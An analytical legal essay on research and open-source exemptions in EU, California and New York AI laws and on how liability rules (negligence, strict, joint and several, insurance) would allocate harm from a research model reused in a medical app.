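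The Nvidia court dismissed a second claim, for vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for infringement by another that it could have stopped. The plaintiffs had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could prevent customers from getting the books. They may amend the claim. The rule makes sense, but it rewards publishers for keeping no control over their data. A university that vets applicants and can cut off their access has more of the power that courts look for than one that simply posts its files. The risk for the careful university is probably small, especially if its data is lawful. Even so, lawmakers who want publishers to know who has their data would not make that knowledge a reason to sue them.

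All these cases are about pictures, videos, faces and books, partly because of how the law calculates damages. Photographers and authors with registered works, YouTube creators and people in Illinois can all claim a fixed sum for each violation without proving what they lost. Lawyers can add up those sums across thousands of people and find a case worth bringing. The patient whose allergy disappeared from her summary has no fixed sum to claim. She would have to prove what went wrong, who was careless and how much it harmed her, and pay her own experts to do it.

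## Research exemptions in AI statutes and proposals to narrow them

To prove any of this, the patient would need records of how developers trained and tested the app's model. A statute can require developers to keep such records and pass them on. The European Union's AI Act does this for many companies, but it exempts much of the research those companies build on. California and New York have passed laws that cover only models far larger than universities are likely to train.

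### The AI Act's exemptions

Most duties under the AI Act fall on the "provider" of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. A system is a finished tool, such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as a language model can. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* defines a provider as any person or body that develops such a system or model and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A university that gives its model away can therefore be a provider.

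Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so it stops helping a university once the work is released. Article 2(6) can still apply after release. It exempts systems and models developed and supplied "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (wording published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the two provisions as complementary and examines Article 2(6) most carefully, which is harder to interpret.

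The word "sole" makes the exemption in Article 2(6) difficult to apply to public releases. A university that trains a model for one study and keeps it in the laboratory clearly qualifies. A university that posts the weights for anyone to download, marked "research only", has a weaker claim. It helps the university that Article 2(6) depends on why it developed and supplied the model, not on what others later did with it. But after LLaMA, the university can foresee that companies will use the weights. The university could also argue that a free research download doesn't place anything on the market, because the Act counts only supply in the course of a commercial activity. The EU's highest court has not yet settled either point.

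Other exemptions depend on the licence. Article 2(12), which DATUREX reproduces, exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which requires labels on AI-generated content, among other things. Article 53(2) excuses publishers of open-source general-purpose models from writing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the publisher must make public the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the publisher must not charge for the model. Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption, and the Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

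| How a publisher releases a general-purpose model | What the publisher owes |
|---|---|
| Solely for scientific research | Nothing |
| Under an open-source licence | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Under a non-commercial licence, but not solely for research | The same, plus documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| Under any licence, with systemic risk | All of the above, plus risk assessments, incident reports and security measures |

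A research-only licence fails the open-source test because it doesn't let everyone use the model. A publisher with a doubtful claim to the research exemption in Article 2(6) therefore has an odd incentive to drop the restriction and invite commercial use, since doing so can reduce its duties. Lawmakers presumably saw public weights as a partial substitute for documentation. They are for some purposes, but nobody can get a list of the training data from them.

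Many researchers may not know that they need an exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the AI Act's duties apply in far more cases than the AI community realizes, and that its exceptions often don't fit the way researchers work.

### A recruitment tool under the EU rules

Suppose a European university trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and releases it for research use only. A company fine-tunes the model to rank job applications and sells the tool to a retailer. The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk.

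A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, so the university's model qualifies. The university still has no obligations if Article 2(6) applies. Otherwise, it must produce the full documentation, because the research-only licence rules out the open-source exemption.

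The company could in principle become the provider of the model itself. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the new training took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Computing rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so the company would have to train on more than 1.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million would take one forty-thousandth of the original computing. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, which here would still take about 800 billion tokens. A company that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own changes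 and new data.

If the university is exempt, nobody has to document the original training, because the company did far too little training of its own to take over that duty.

The company is still the provider of the finished recruitment tool. Under the high-risk rules it must show, among other things, that its training data meet quality criteria covering their origin, collection and possible biases. The Commission lists the origin of the training data and the methods used to select them among the information a model's provider normally gives downstream companies, but the company can no longer insist that an exempt university supply it. It can run its own tests, for example by changing the names on identical applications and comparing the rankings. But if the tool ranks women lower, the company may be unable to tell whether the bias came from the university's data or its own. It also can't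 check whether its test applications were in the training text, which would make the results look too good.

Article 25(4) is meant to help with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act. The new Article 25(4) expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and companies or publishers that breach it can now face fines. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Read literally, the article would require a university that falls outside Article 2(6) to have a written agreement with every company that puts its model into a high-risk product, including companies it does not know about. A sensible regulator would start with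 the company, because the company knows where it got the model.

The retailer's duties are lighter. As the deployer, it must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. If the retailer instead buys a general writing assistant and its own staff turn it into a tool for ranking applicants, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The company that sold the assistant must then give the retailer technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing.

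The company can avoid all of that by stating clearly that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. This gives a disclaimer more legal force than it usually has. The rule is reasonable in that a seller shouldn't have to support a use it ruled out. But the sentence is easy to add, so most sellers of general tools will probably include it, and the retailer will then take on a provider's duties without knowing what a provider knows about the system. A better rule would let the company refuse technical support but require it to hand over any list of known failures it already has.

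The medical app is less certain to count as high-risk. It probably would if regulators class it as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but an app that only transcribes appointments may not be one, even though its mistakes can hurt people.

### What regulators can enforce in late 2026

None of Article 25 applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the research and open-source exemptions.

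A recruitment tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules until somebody significantly changes its design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company therefore has a year to sell a tool built on a poorly documented research model and then leave it alone. This gives the company a perverse incentive not to improve the tool.

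The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If the recruitment company's model came from a provider with no exemption, the company could already demand documentation.

Supervision is also divided along the supply chain. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and the Omnibus gave it sole charge of most systems built by the same company as the model, so a large company that makes both deals mainly with one regulator. When different organisations make the model and the system, a national authority usually supervises the system. A rejected applicant who complains about the recruitment tool would reach an authority that can question the company but has no direct power over the model.

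The Act's newest rules, on deepfakes, have applied since 2 December 2026. They ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the ban, because the exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't cover anything that falls under Article 5.

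Even so, the publisher of a model like Stable Diffusion could reasonably argue that the ban covers systems, and that bare weights are only a component of one. The second part of the ban also applies only if people can get the images without "significant technical modification" of the system. Training a LoRA on 20 photographs might count as such a modification, though downloading a finished LoRA surely shouldn't. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), once people get round the safeguards, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". A publisher that can't recall its weights may therefore have to do less than a company that runs its own service.

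The ban on using such systems doesn't cover the most likely offender either. The Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague for his own amusement would have to be held liable under other laws. Fines would not compensate the colleague or the patient with the missing allergy. Compensation depends on national law and, for some kinds of harm, the EU's Product Liability Directive.

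### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals with catastrophes rather than ordinary products (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies extra duties to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

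Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original version also covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, as Alpaca was. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

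New York's AI law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, *Section 1426*, 2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's law has no broad equivalent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

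The exemption makes little practical difference. The university in the recruitment example would need about 600 times as much computing to reach 10²⁶ operations. Columbia University would be exempt if it reached that threshold, while MIT and a nonprofit such as EleutherAI would not. Despite the exemption, a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). Exempt universities may still care about rules for the companies whose open models they build on.

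California's law has something close to a research exemption in its definition of "deploy", which New York copied. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company could send its weights to a few dozen testers without publishing a report. It would be hard to apply this to a public download marked "research only". The developer would have to publish a report listing its restrictions on how the model is used, but neither law requires it to enforce them.

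Companies further down the chain are mostly outside both laws. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model doesn't seem to become a frontier developer, because it hasn't itself used 10²⁶ operations. Neither law gives it a right to documentation beyond what the developer makes public. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, but these penalties don't compensate victims.

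High thresholds are reasonable for laws about mass harm because they spare thousands of small projects from paperwork. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous, and that it might then need to pass more laws. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

### Atkinson's safe harbour

Atkinson proposes a different kind of research exemption, a safe harbour that would protect institutions from liability for activities the law ordinarily prohibits, provided they meet certain conditions. An institution would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is scientific research rather than product development. It would also have to release everything under share-alike licences for non-commercial use, and only to verified researchers. A group that failed these conditions could make its case to "an appropriate democratic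 body". A publisher whose data are all licensed or in the public domain would not need the exemption and could choose any release terms.

The three best-known nonprofit publishers would all fail with their main releases.

| Condition | LAION's video dataset | Ai2's recent datasets | EleutherAI's Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Yes | Yes | An informal group at the time |
| Mainly scientific research | Probably | Probably | Probably |
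| Non-commercial and share-alike | Non-commercial only | No | No |
| Verified researchers only | For the full videos only | No | No |

LAION comes closest to complying because it already approves each applicant for the full videos. It could comply by adding a share-alike term and closing the open downloads of clips and frames. LAION-5B was much further from complying, since anyone could download the list and use it commercially.

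Ai2 would have to reverse its policy. Atkinson says Ai2 replaced the motto "AI for the Common Good" with "Truly Open AI", which he sees as treating openness as an end in itself. He also worries about research groups that run public chatbots to gather users' conversations, because they treat each problem they find as a reason to collect more data, until they behave much like OpenAI. If Ai2 went far enough in that direction, it might also fail the research condition.

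EleutherAI now has a nonprofit institute, but The Pile still wouldn't qualify for the safe harbour in Atkinson's plan, because anyone could download it and Books3 came with a licence to sell the books. EleutherAI's later Common Pile wouldn't need the safe harbour if its public-domain and open-licence labels are correct. The best feature of the plan is that dataset publishers can keep their work fully open simply by using such material.

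An ordinary share-alike licence would defeat the purpose of admitting only verified researchers, because it lets recipients pass copies to anybody who accepts the same terms. Publishers would need a custom agreement that allows sharing only within the approved group. Atkinson also doesn't define a verified researcher. MegaFace's applicants included the head of Clearview AI. A scientist at Snap or Google might qualify too, and could take what they learned back to a product team.

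The four conditions also do not limit who may fund the nonprofit. Under German copyright law, by contrast, it matters whether a company has decisive influence and preferential access. Atkinson relies on the non-commercial term to stop a sponsor from using the results, but audits of licence labels suggest that most people downstream would ignore that term.

Atkinson's approach also conflicts with the EU's. A publisher that met his conditions would lose the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), which requires public weights and a licence to use them freely. But it would have a much stronger claim to the research exemption in Article 2(6), since a model available only to approved researchers is plausibly for research alone. His approach seems better suited to data that the publisher had no permission to copy. For a model trained on lawful data, the EU is right to encourage openness, though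 it should ask for better records in return.

### Duties for hosting sites

Atkinson would also make sites like Hugging Face responsible for what they distribute. They would have to require a full model card for every model and a datasheet (a similar document for datasets), and make uploaders correct improper licences. They would need a procedure for removing files if the uploader had a fair chance to fix a problem and didn't. They could not profit from material that they knew, or reasonably should have known, helped people break contracts, infringe copyright or invade privacy.

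The documentation rule is the most useful part. Few models on Hugging Face list their training data, and the site could change that by refusing uploads that leave the field blank. Uploaders could still lie, but it is easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement than for a blank field. Correcting licences would help less, because no licence label would have made it lawful to distribute Books3.

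The "should have known" test would work in obvious cases, such as Civitai's thousands of models named after the women they depicted. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that might contain pirated books, and a cautious host might delete lawful research to avoid liability. The AI Act doesn't address the question because it leaves the EU's existing rules on hosts' liability unchanged.

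### What open-research advocates object to

EleutherAI and other commercial and nonprofit open-source organisations raised similar concerns while the EU was drafting the AI Act. In EleutherAI's *supporting OS in the AIAct*, they warned of "impractical barriers" and asked lawmakers to clarify that collaborating on open-source AI and posting components in public repositories would not trigger the Act's requirements. They also wanted a research exemption that worked in practice.

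The most obvious objection to Atkinson's stricter plan is its cost, and he concedes that it could make open development "prohibitively expensive and complex". He replies that supporters of open development haven't shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. The safe harbour is a better reply, and it largely answers the objection, at least for universities. Even at ten cents a picture, licences for everything in LAION-5B would cost $585 million, which no nonprofit could pay. A nonprofit that met the safe harbour's four conditions would presumably avoid that bill and pay mainly for checking applicants and keeping records.

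The proposal is less convincing on independent researchers. Under Atkinson's rules, a group of volunteers like the one that started LAION would have to set up a nonprofit before it could begin, and its members might not count as verified researchers when they requested others' data. They could apply to the democratic body, but Atkinson doesn't say what that body would be, how long it would take or what evidence it would require. A public office that checked people's projects rather than their employers, and had to answer within a few weeks, would meet most of these objections.

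Advocates also fear that the rules would help the largest companies. Atkinson argues that open models haven't broken up the AI oligopoly anyway, which may be true, but restricting them could still do harm. Anthropic could afford its settlement with authors, and Google already has YouTube's videos, while a startup that loses access to free research data may have no alternative it can afford. Atkinson would hold open and closed developers to the same standards, so large companies would also lose the benefit of collections like Books3. That would make the rules fairer in principle, but the proposal doesn't adequately address the difference in wealth.

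Some startups would turn to the permissively licensed models that Chinese companies publish, which an American safe harbour for nonprofits would not affect. The duties Atkinson proposes for hosting sites might affect these models, because many of the Chinese companies also distribute their weights through Hugging Face.

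## Liability proposals compared on one case

A safe harbour only settles who doesn't have to pay. When the patient with the missing allergy sues, the court still needs a rule for dividing her loss among everyone else in the chain, and in the United States the choice of rule has become political. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new regulations to keep AI safe, although experts say that American law may not cover AI agents that go rogue. At the start of October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third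 parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals are aimed at AI companies, but a university that trains a model is also a developer.

### The university's choice

Suppose a university trained the language model inside the medical app and released the weights publicly, marked "research only". A startup ignored the label, built the app and sold it to clinics. The startup is the integrator, the company that builds other people's components into a product. There is a 5% chance that, over the model's life, the app will leave allergies out of summaries and cause injuries that cost patients $20 million in total.

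The university could have gated access by checking each applicant and refusing those who planned to use the model on patients without testing it. Gating would have cost $200,000 and cut the chance of harm to 1%. All these figures are invented.

The expected loss is the probability of the harm times its cost. It is $1 million without gating and $200,000 with it, so gating saves $800,000 and is clearly worth $200,000. But a university that looks only at its own budget counts only the part of the saving that it would otherwise have had to pay. It gates if

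share of the loss × $800,000 > $200,000

which means that it must expect to bear more than 25% of the loss. The startup has $5 million in every version of the case. The university can at first pay whatever it owes.

### Negligence

Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes judge reasonableness by a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a careful person takes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A university that saves $200,000 by exposing patients to $800,000 of expected harm fails that test.

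If a court would split the loss equally between a careless university and a careless startup, the university's expected liability without gating is $500,000. With gating it falls to zero, because a careful university owes nothing even if an accident happens. A negligence rule therefore gives the university a stronger reason to gate than its 50% share suggests. But patients hurt despite the gating can collect only the startup's $5 million.

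The patients also have to prove that the university was careless, and most of the evidence is in the university's files. The university would owe half the loss if they succeeded, so it restricts access only if it thinks they have more than a 40% chance of proving carelessness.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. The patients would still have had to show that the university had a duty to gate. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because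 it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected to the withdrawal.

American senators have discussed a federal duty of care for AI developers. Under the version reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would give a regulator the evidence before anyone was hurt, though only for the large companies and catastrophic risks the senators have in mind.

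### Liability on the integrator alone

Europe has mostly chosen a different rule for components from non-commercial developers. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules from 1985. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that took every care must still compensate people injured by its defective product, and no contract or disclaimer can limit what it owes them.

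The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its introduction, this exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, injured people can claim against the manufacturer but not against the software's authors.

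The directive's open-source exclusion doesn't cover a research-only model, for the same reason that the model fails the AI Act's open-source test. The university is probably not liable anyway, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market, and giving a model to researchers is not normally a commercial activity. But the university would have to prove this, whereas the directive doesn't apply to a publisher covered by the exclusion.

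Gating could even make the university's position slightly worse. According to the introduction, open-source software supplied in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. An access form collects names and employers for a different purpose. A court would probably not find that the university supplied the software in exchange for these data, and it should not, since that would expose a university to strict liability for checking who its users are.

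The patients have a fairly good claim against the startup. They must normally prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A summary that omits a recorded allergy may well count as such a malfunction. The court also presumes the causal link when the injury is typical of the defect.

The startup can't reduce its liability by blaming the university for the model or the doctor for not checking the notes. It also can't rely on Matthias's argument about the learning elevator, that nobody controlled what the machine would do. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The startup's best defence is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific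 knowledge of the time, but member states may remove that defence for some products.

This rule does nothing to encourage gating. The university's share of the liability is zero, so it posts the weights openly. If the harm occurs, the patients recover $5 million of their $20 million loss.

The startup would gain nothing by paying the university to gate the release. It can lose at most $5 million, and gating would reduce the chance of that loss by four percentage points. That reduction is worth $200,000 to the startup, which is exactly what gating costs. The startup also may not exist yet when the university publishes.

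The case for the rule is that the startup chose the model, knew about the patients and could have tested the app. Atkinson objects to this kind of special treatment for open-source publishers. He expects them to cite their inability to recall or repair a released model as a legal defence, and replies that difficulty doesn't excuse breaking the law. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a downstream company may be technically unable to reverse an upstream choice, so even a conscientious startup might have to abandon the model rather than fix it. That may be the right outcome for a model its makers never meant for clinics. The rule's more serious weakness is that the integrator often can't pay damages.

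The Product Liability Directive leaves other national law in place, so the patients could still sue the university for negligence. For that claim, they would have needed the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The Product Liability Directive lets them demand evidence from the defendant, but it doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, and the university is a third party in a claim against the startup.

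### Strict liability for developers

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, applies further up the supply chain. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own or someone else's use. The bill has no exemption for research or open-source software, so it would cover the university and even a group of volunteers.

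The bill lets people sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, which covers misuse the developer could reasonably foresee, and it matters most for gating. The bill defines design as the system's characteristics, training data, training and testing, which doesn't obviously include deciding who may download it. A patient might therefore struggle to argue that open release was careless design. Strict liability doesn't require her to argue that, but she must still show that the model itself was defective.

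A research-only label would have more force than usual under this bill. A deployer (anyone who uses or operates an AI system) becomes liable as a developer if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended use. The university stated an intended use when it wrote "research only", and the startup ignored it. The label doesn't clear the university of liability, though, because a developer in 2026 can easily foresee that companies will disregard such labels.

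The bill would probably not cover dataset publishers, because it applies to systems that make or help make predictions or decisions, and a collection of pictures does neither. Design includes the choice of training data, so a developer who trains on a bad dataset is responsible for choosing it.

Supporters of the bill include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Lawyers who bring such suits would gain from the bill, though that doesn't make them wrong. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review raises a more specific worry, that people could sue over harm that happened before the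 bill became law. A university that released a model in 2023 could then be sued over past harm, when it can no longer go back and restrict access to the model.

More senators signed on to the bill in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. But as of June 2026, BillTrack50 listed no formal action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Weil's punitive damages

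Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the best-known case for relying on lawsuits to control the most powerful AI. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing such systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which are already subject to strict liability. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* criticizes current American law for requiring people to prove negligence and for rarely allowing courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss.

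The second fault matters because some disasters are too large for anyone to pay for. Weil explains in the magazine Noema that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, making it even bigger costs the company nothing. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the proposal, would have courts impose liability for such disasters earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that people can take to court.

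Suppose releasing a powerful model carries a 5% chance of a $20 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million, but no court could collect $100 billion. To make the developer bear that expected cost, a court would have to add punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident. Since that accident has only a 5% chance of happening, the punitive damages would need to be $10 million ÷ 5%, or $200 million.

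A developer could respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the large risk alone. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked, so that damages are high only where the precautions that prevent the accident would also make the disaster less likely. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and how much a particular precaution would reduce that chance.

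Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem, that developers create risks for other people.

The critics seem to be right about research releases. Missing allergies are almost no evidence of catastrophic risk, so Weil's formula would add little to the award against the university. If the formula did add $200 million, few research groups could pay it. Weil's proposal is designed for rich companies and works better the richer they are.

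### Who answers for a modified model

The startup will probably have fine-tuned the university's model, which raises the question of when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility.

California's SB 1047 would have used compute and spending thresholds to determine who was responsible for a fine-tuned model. The legislature passed the bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, including harms from copies and modified versions. Responsibility would have passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

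The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, opposed it because developers can't predict every use of their models. She feared that developers would stop sharing their models. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size instead of how risky their use was.

The threshold makes sense given how cheap Alpaca was to make. Removing a model's safeguards can cost as little, so under a lower threshold a company could have passed responsibility to the first hobbyist who altered its model. The bill would not have applied to the medical app, because the university's model is too small and $20 million of injuries is too little harm to qualify.

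Other texts rely on judgement rather than numbers. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for American states. It would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's purpose and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A research-only label helps the university show that it did not authorise a change, but does not help it show that it did not reasonably anticipate one.

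The Product Liability Directive has a similar test. Where product-safety rules set no standard of their own, a change isn't substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in its original risk assessment, so whoever makes the change doesn't become the manufacturer. A company that anticipates how others might modify its model can therefore keep more of the liability than one that doesn't. A court could reduce this problem by asking what the company should have foreseen instead of what it wrote down.

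### Sharing the loss

The simplest rule is several liability, under which each party pays only its own share of the damages. If the university and the startup are equally responsible, each owes 50%, or $10 million. Facing that liability, the university restricts access to the model. The startup has only $5 million, so the patients don't receive the other $5 million it owes them.

Joint and several liability protects the patients better. They may collect the whole loss from either party, and whoever overpays can try to recover the excess from the other. The startup contributes its $5 million and the university pays the remaining $15 million, or 75% of the loss, so the patients recover everything. Facing that liability, the university gates the release. The objection is that the university pays three times as much as an equally responsible startup because the startup is poor. Many American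 states have restricted joint and several liability for this reason.

The Product Liability Directive applies joint and several liability when more than one manufacturer is liable. If a company had sold the startup the same model and the model had been defective, the patients could have claimed the full $20 million from that company. A small software company can get the startup to agree not to seek reimbursement from it, but this agreement doesn't bind the patients. The Future of Life Institute's model bill also provides for joint and several liability along the chain.

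The AI LEAD Act is harder to classify because it makes a developer and deployer who share the blame "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm that each one caused, which in practice is several liability. Another clause protects the patients if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, since the deployer can then owe whatever the developer would have owed.

The startup is the developer of the app and the clinics are deployers. If the startup went bankrupt, the clinics might have to pay its $10 million, while the university would still owe 50% and would still gate access to the model. This is hard on a clinic that had no way to inspect the model. But clinics usually have insurance, and they would have a strong reason to ask whether a startup could pay for its mistakes before buying its app. The clause would not make a university take over the debts of a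 bankrupt clinic.

### Defendants who can't pay

Now suppose the university can pay only $3 million, perhaps because it published the model through a separate institute with few assets. Under joint and several liability it legally owes $15 million, but it can lose only $3 million, or 15% of the loss. Gating saves it $120,000 and costs $200,000, so it doesn't gate. The patients recover $8 million of their $20 million.

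The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, and larger awards don't help. If the injuries cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the institute would still lose $3 million. Under strict liability, it gates only if it has more than $5 million to lose. Negligence lowers that threshold to $4 million, because gating then removes the whole 5% risk of paying.

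A rule that ties liability to wealth also rewards a university for setting up the institute. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between the two, but a university usually has legitimate reasons for it.

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the premium reflects the risk. Suppose the institute must insure the full $15 million. A break-even insurer would charge $750,000 for an open release and $150,000 for a gated one. The $600,000 saving is more than the $200,000 cost of gating, so the institute gates. The insurer doesn't need to measure the risk perfectly, since any discount above $200,000 is enough.

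If the insurer can't tell whether a publisher really checks its applicants, it will charge every publisher the same premium, and insurance will weaken the incentive to check. The institute would pay the same premium with or without gating, and the insurer would compensate the patients, so gating would save the institute nothing. Insurers set prices from past claims, but research releases have produced hardly any, so insurers would probably have to begin by inspecting each publisher's access procedure, as fire insurers inspect buildings.

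Who must buy the insurance also matters. If only the startup has to carry $20 million of cover, the patients recover everything, but the institute still can't lose more than $3 million and doesn't restrict access to the model.

| Rule | University's share of the loss | What gating saves it | Does it gate for $200,000? | What patients recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 50% if careless | $500,000 | Yes | $5 million |
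| Integrator alone | None | Nothing | No | $5 million |
| Strict liability, equal several shares | 50% | $400,000 | Yes | $15 million |
| Strict liability, joint and several | 75% | $600,000 | Yes | $20 million |
| The same, but the university has only $3 million | 15% | $120,000 | No | $8 million |
| The same, with insurance priced by risk | 75%, insured | $600,000 | Yes | $20 million |
| The same, with insurance at a flat price | 75%, insured | Nothing | No | $20 million |

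No general law in Europe or the United States requires insurance for AI, though some have proposed it. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The Commission left both requirements out of its 2022 proposal and planned to reconsider them later. Weil now proposes combining strict liability with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). Under that approach, the publisher of a small medical model might need little or no insurance.

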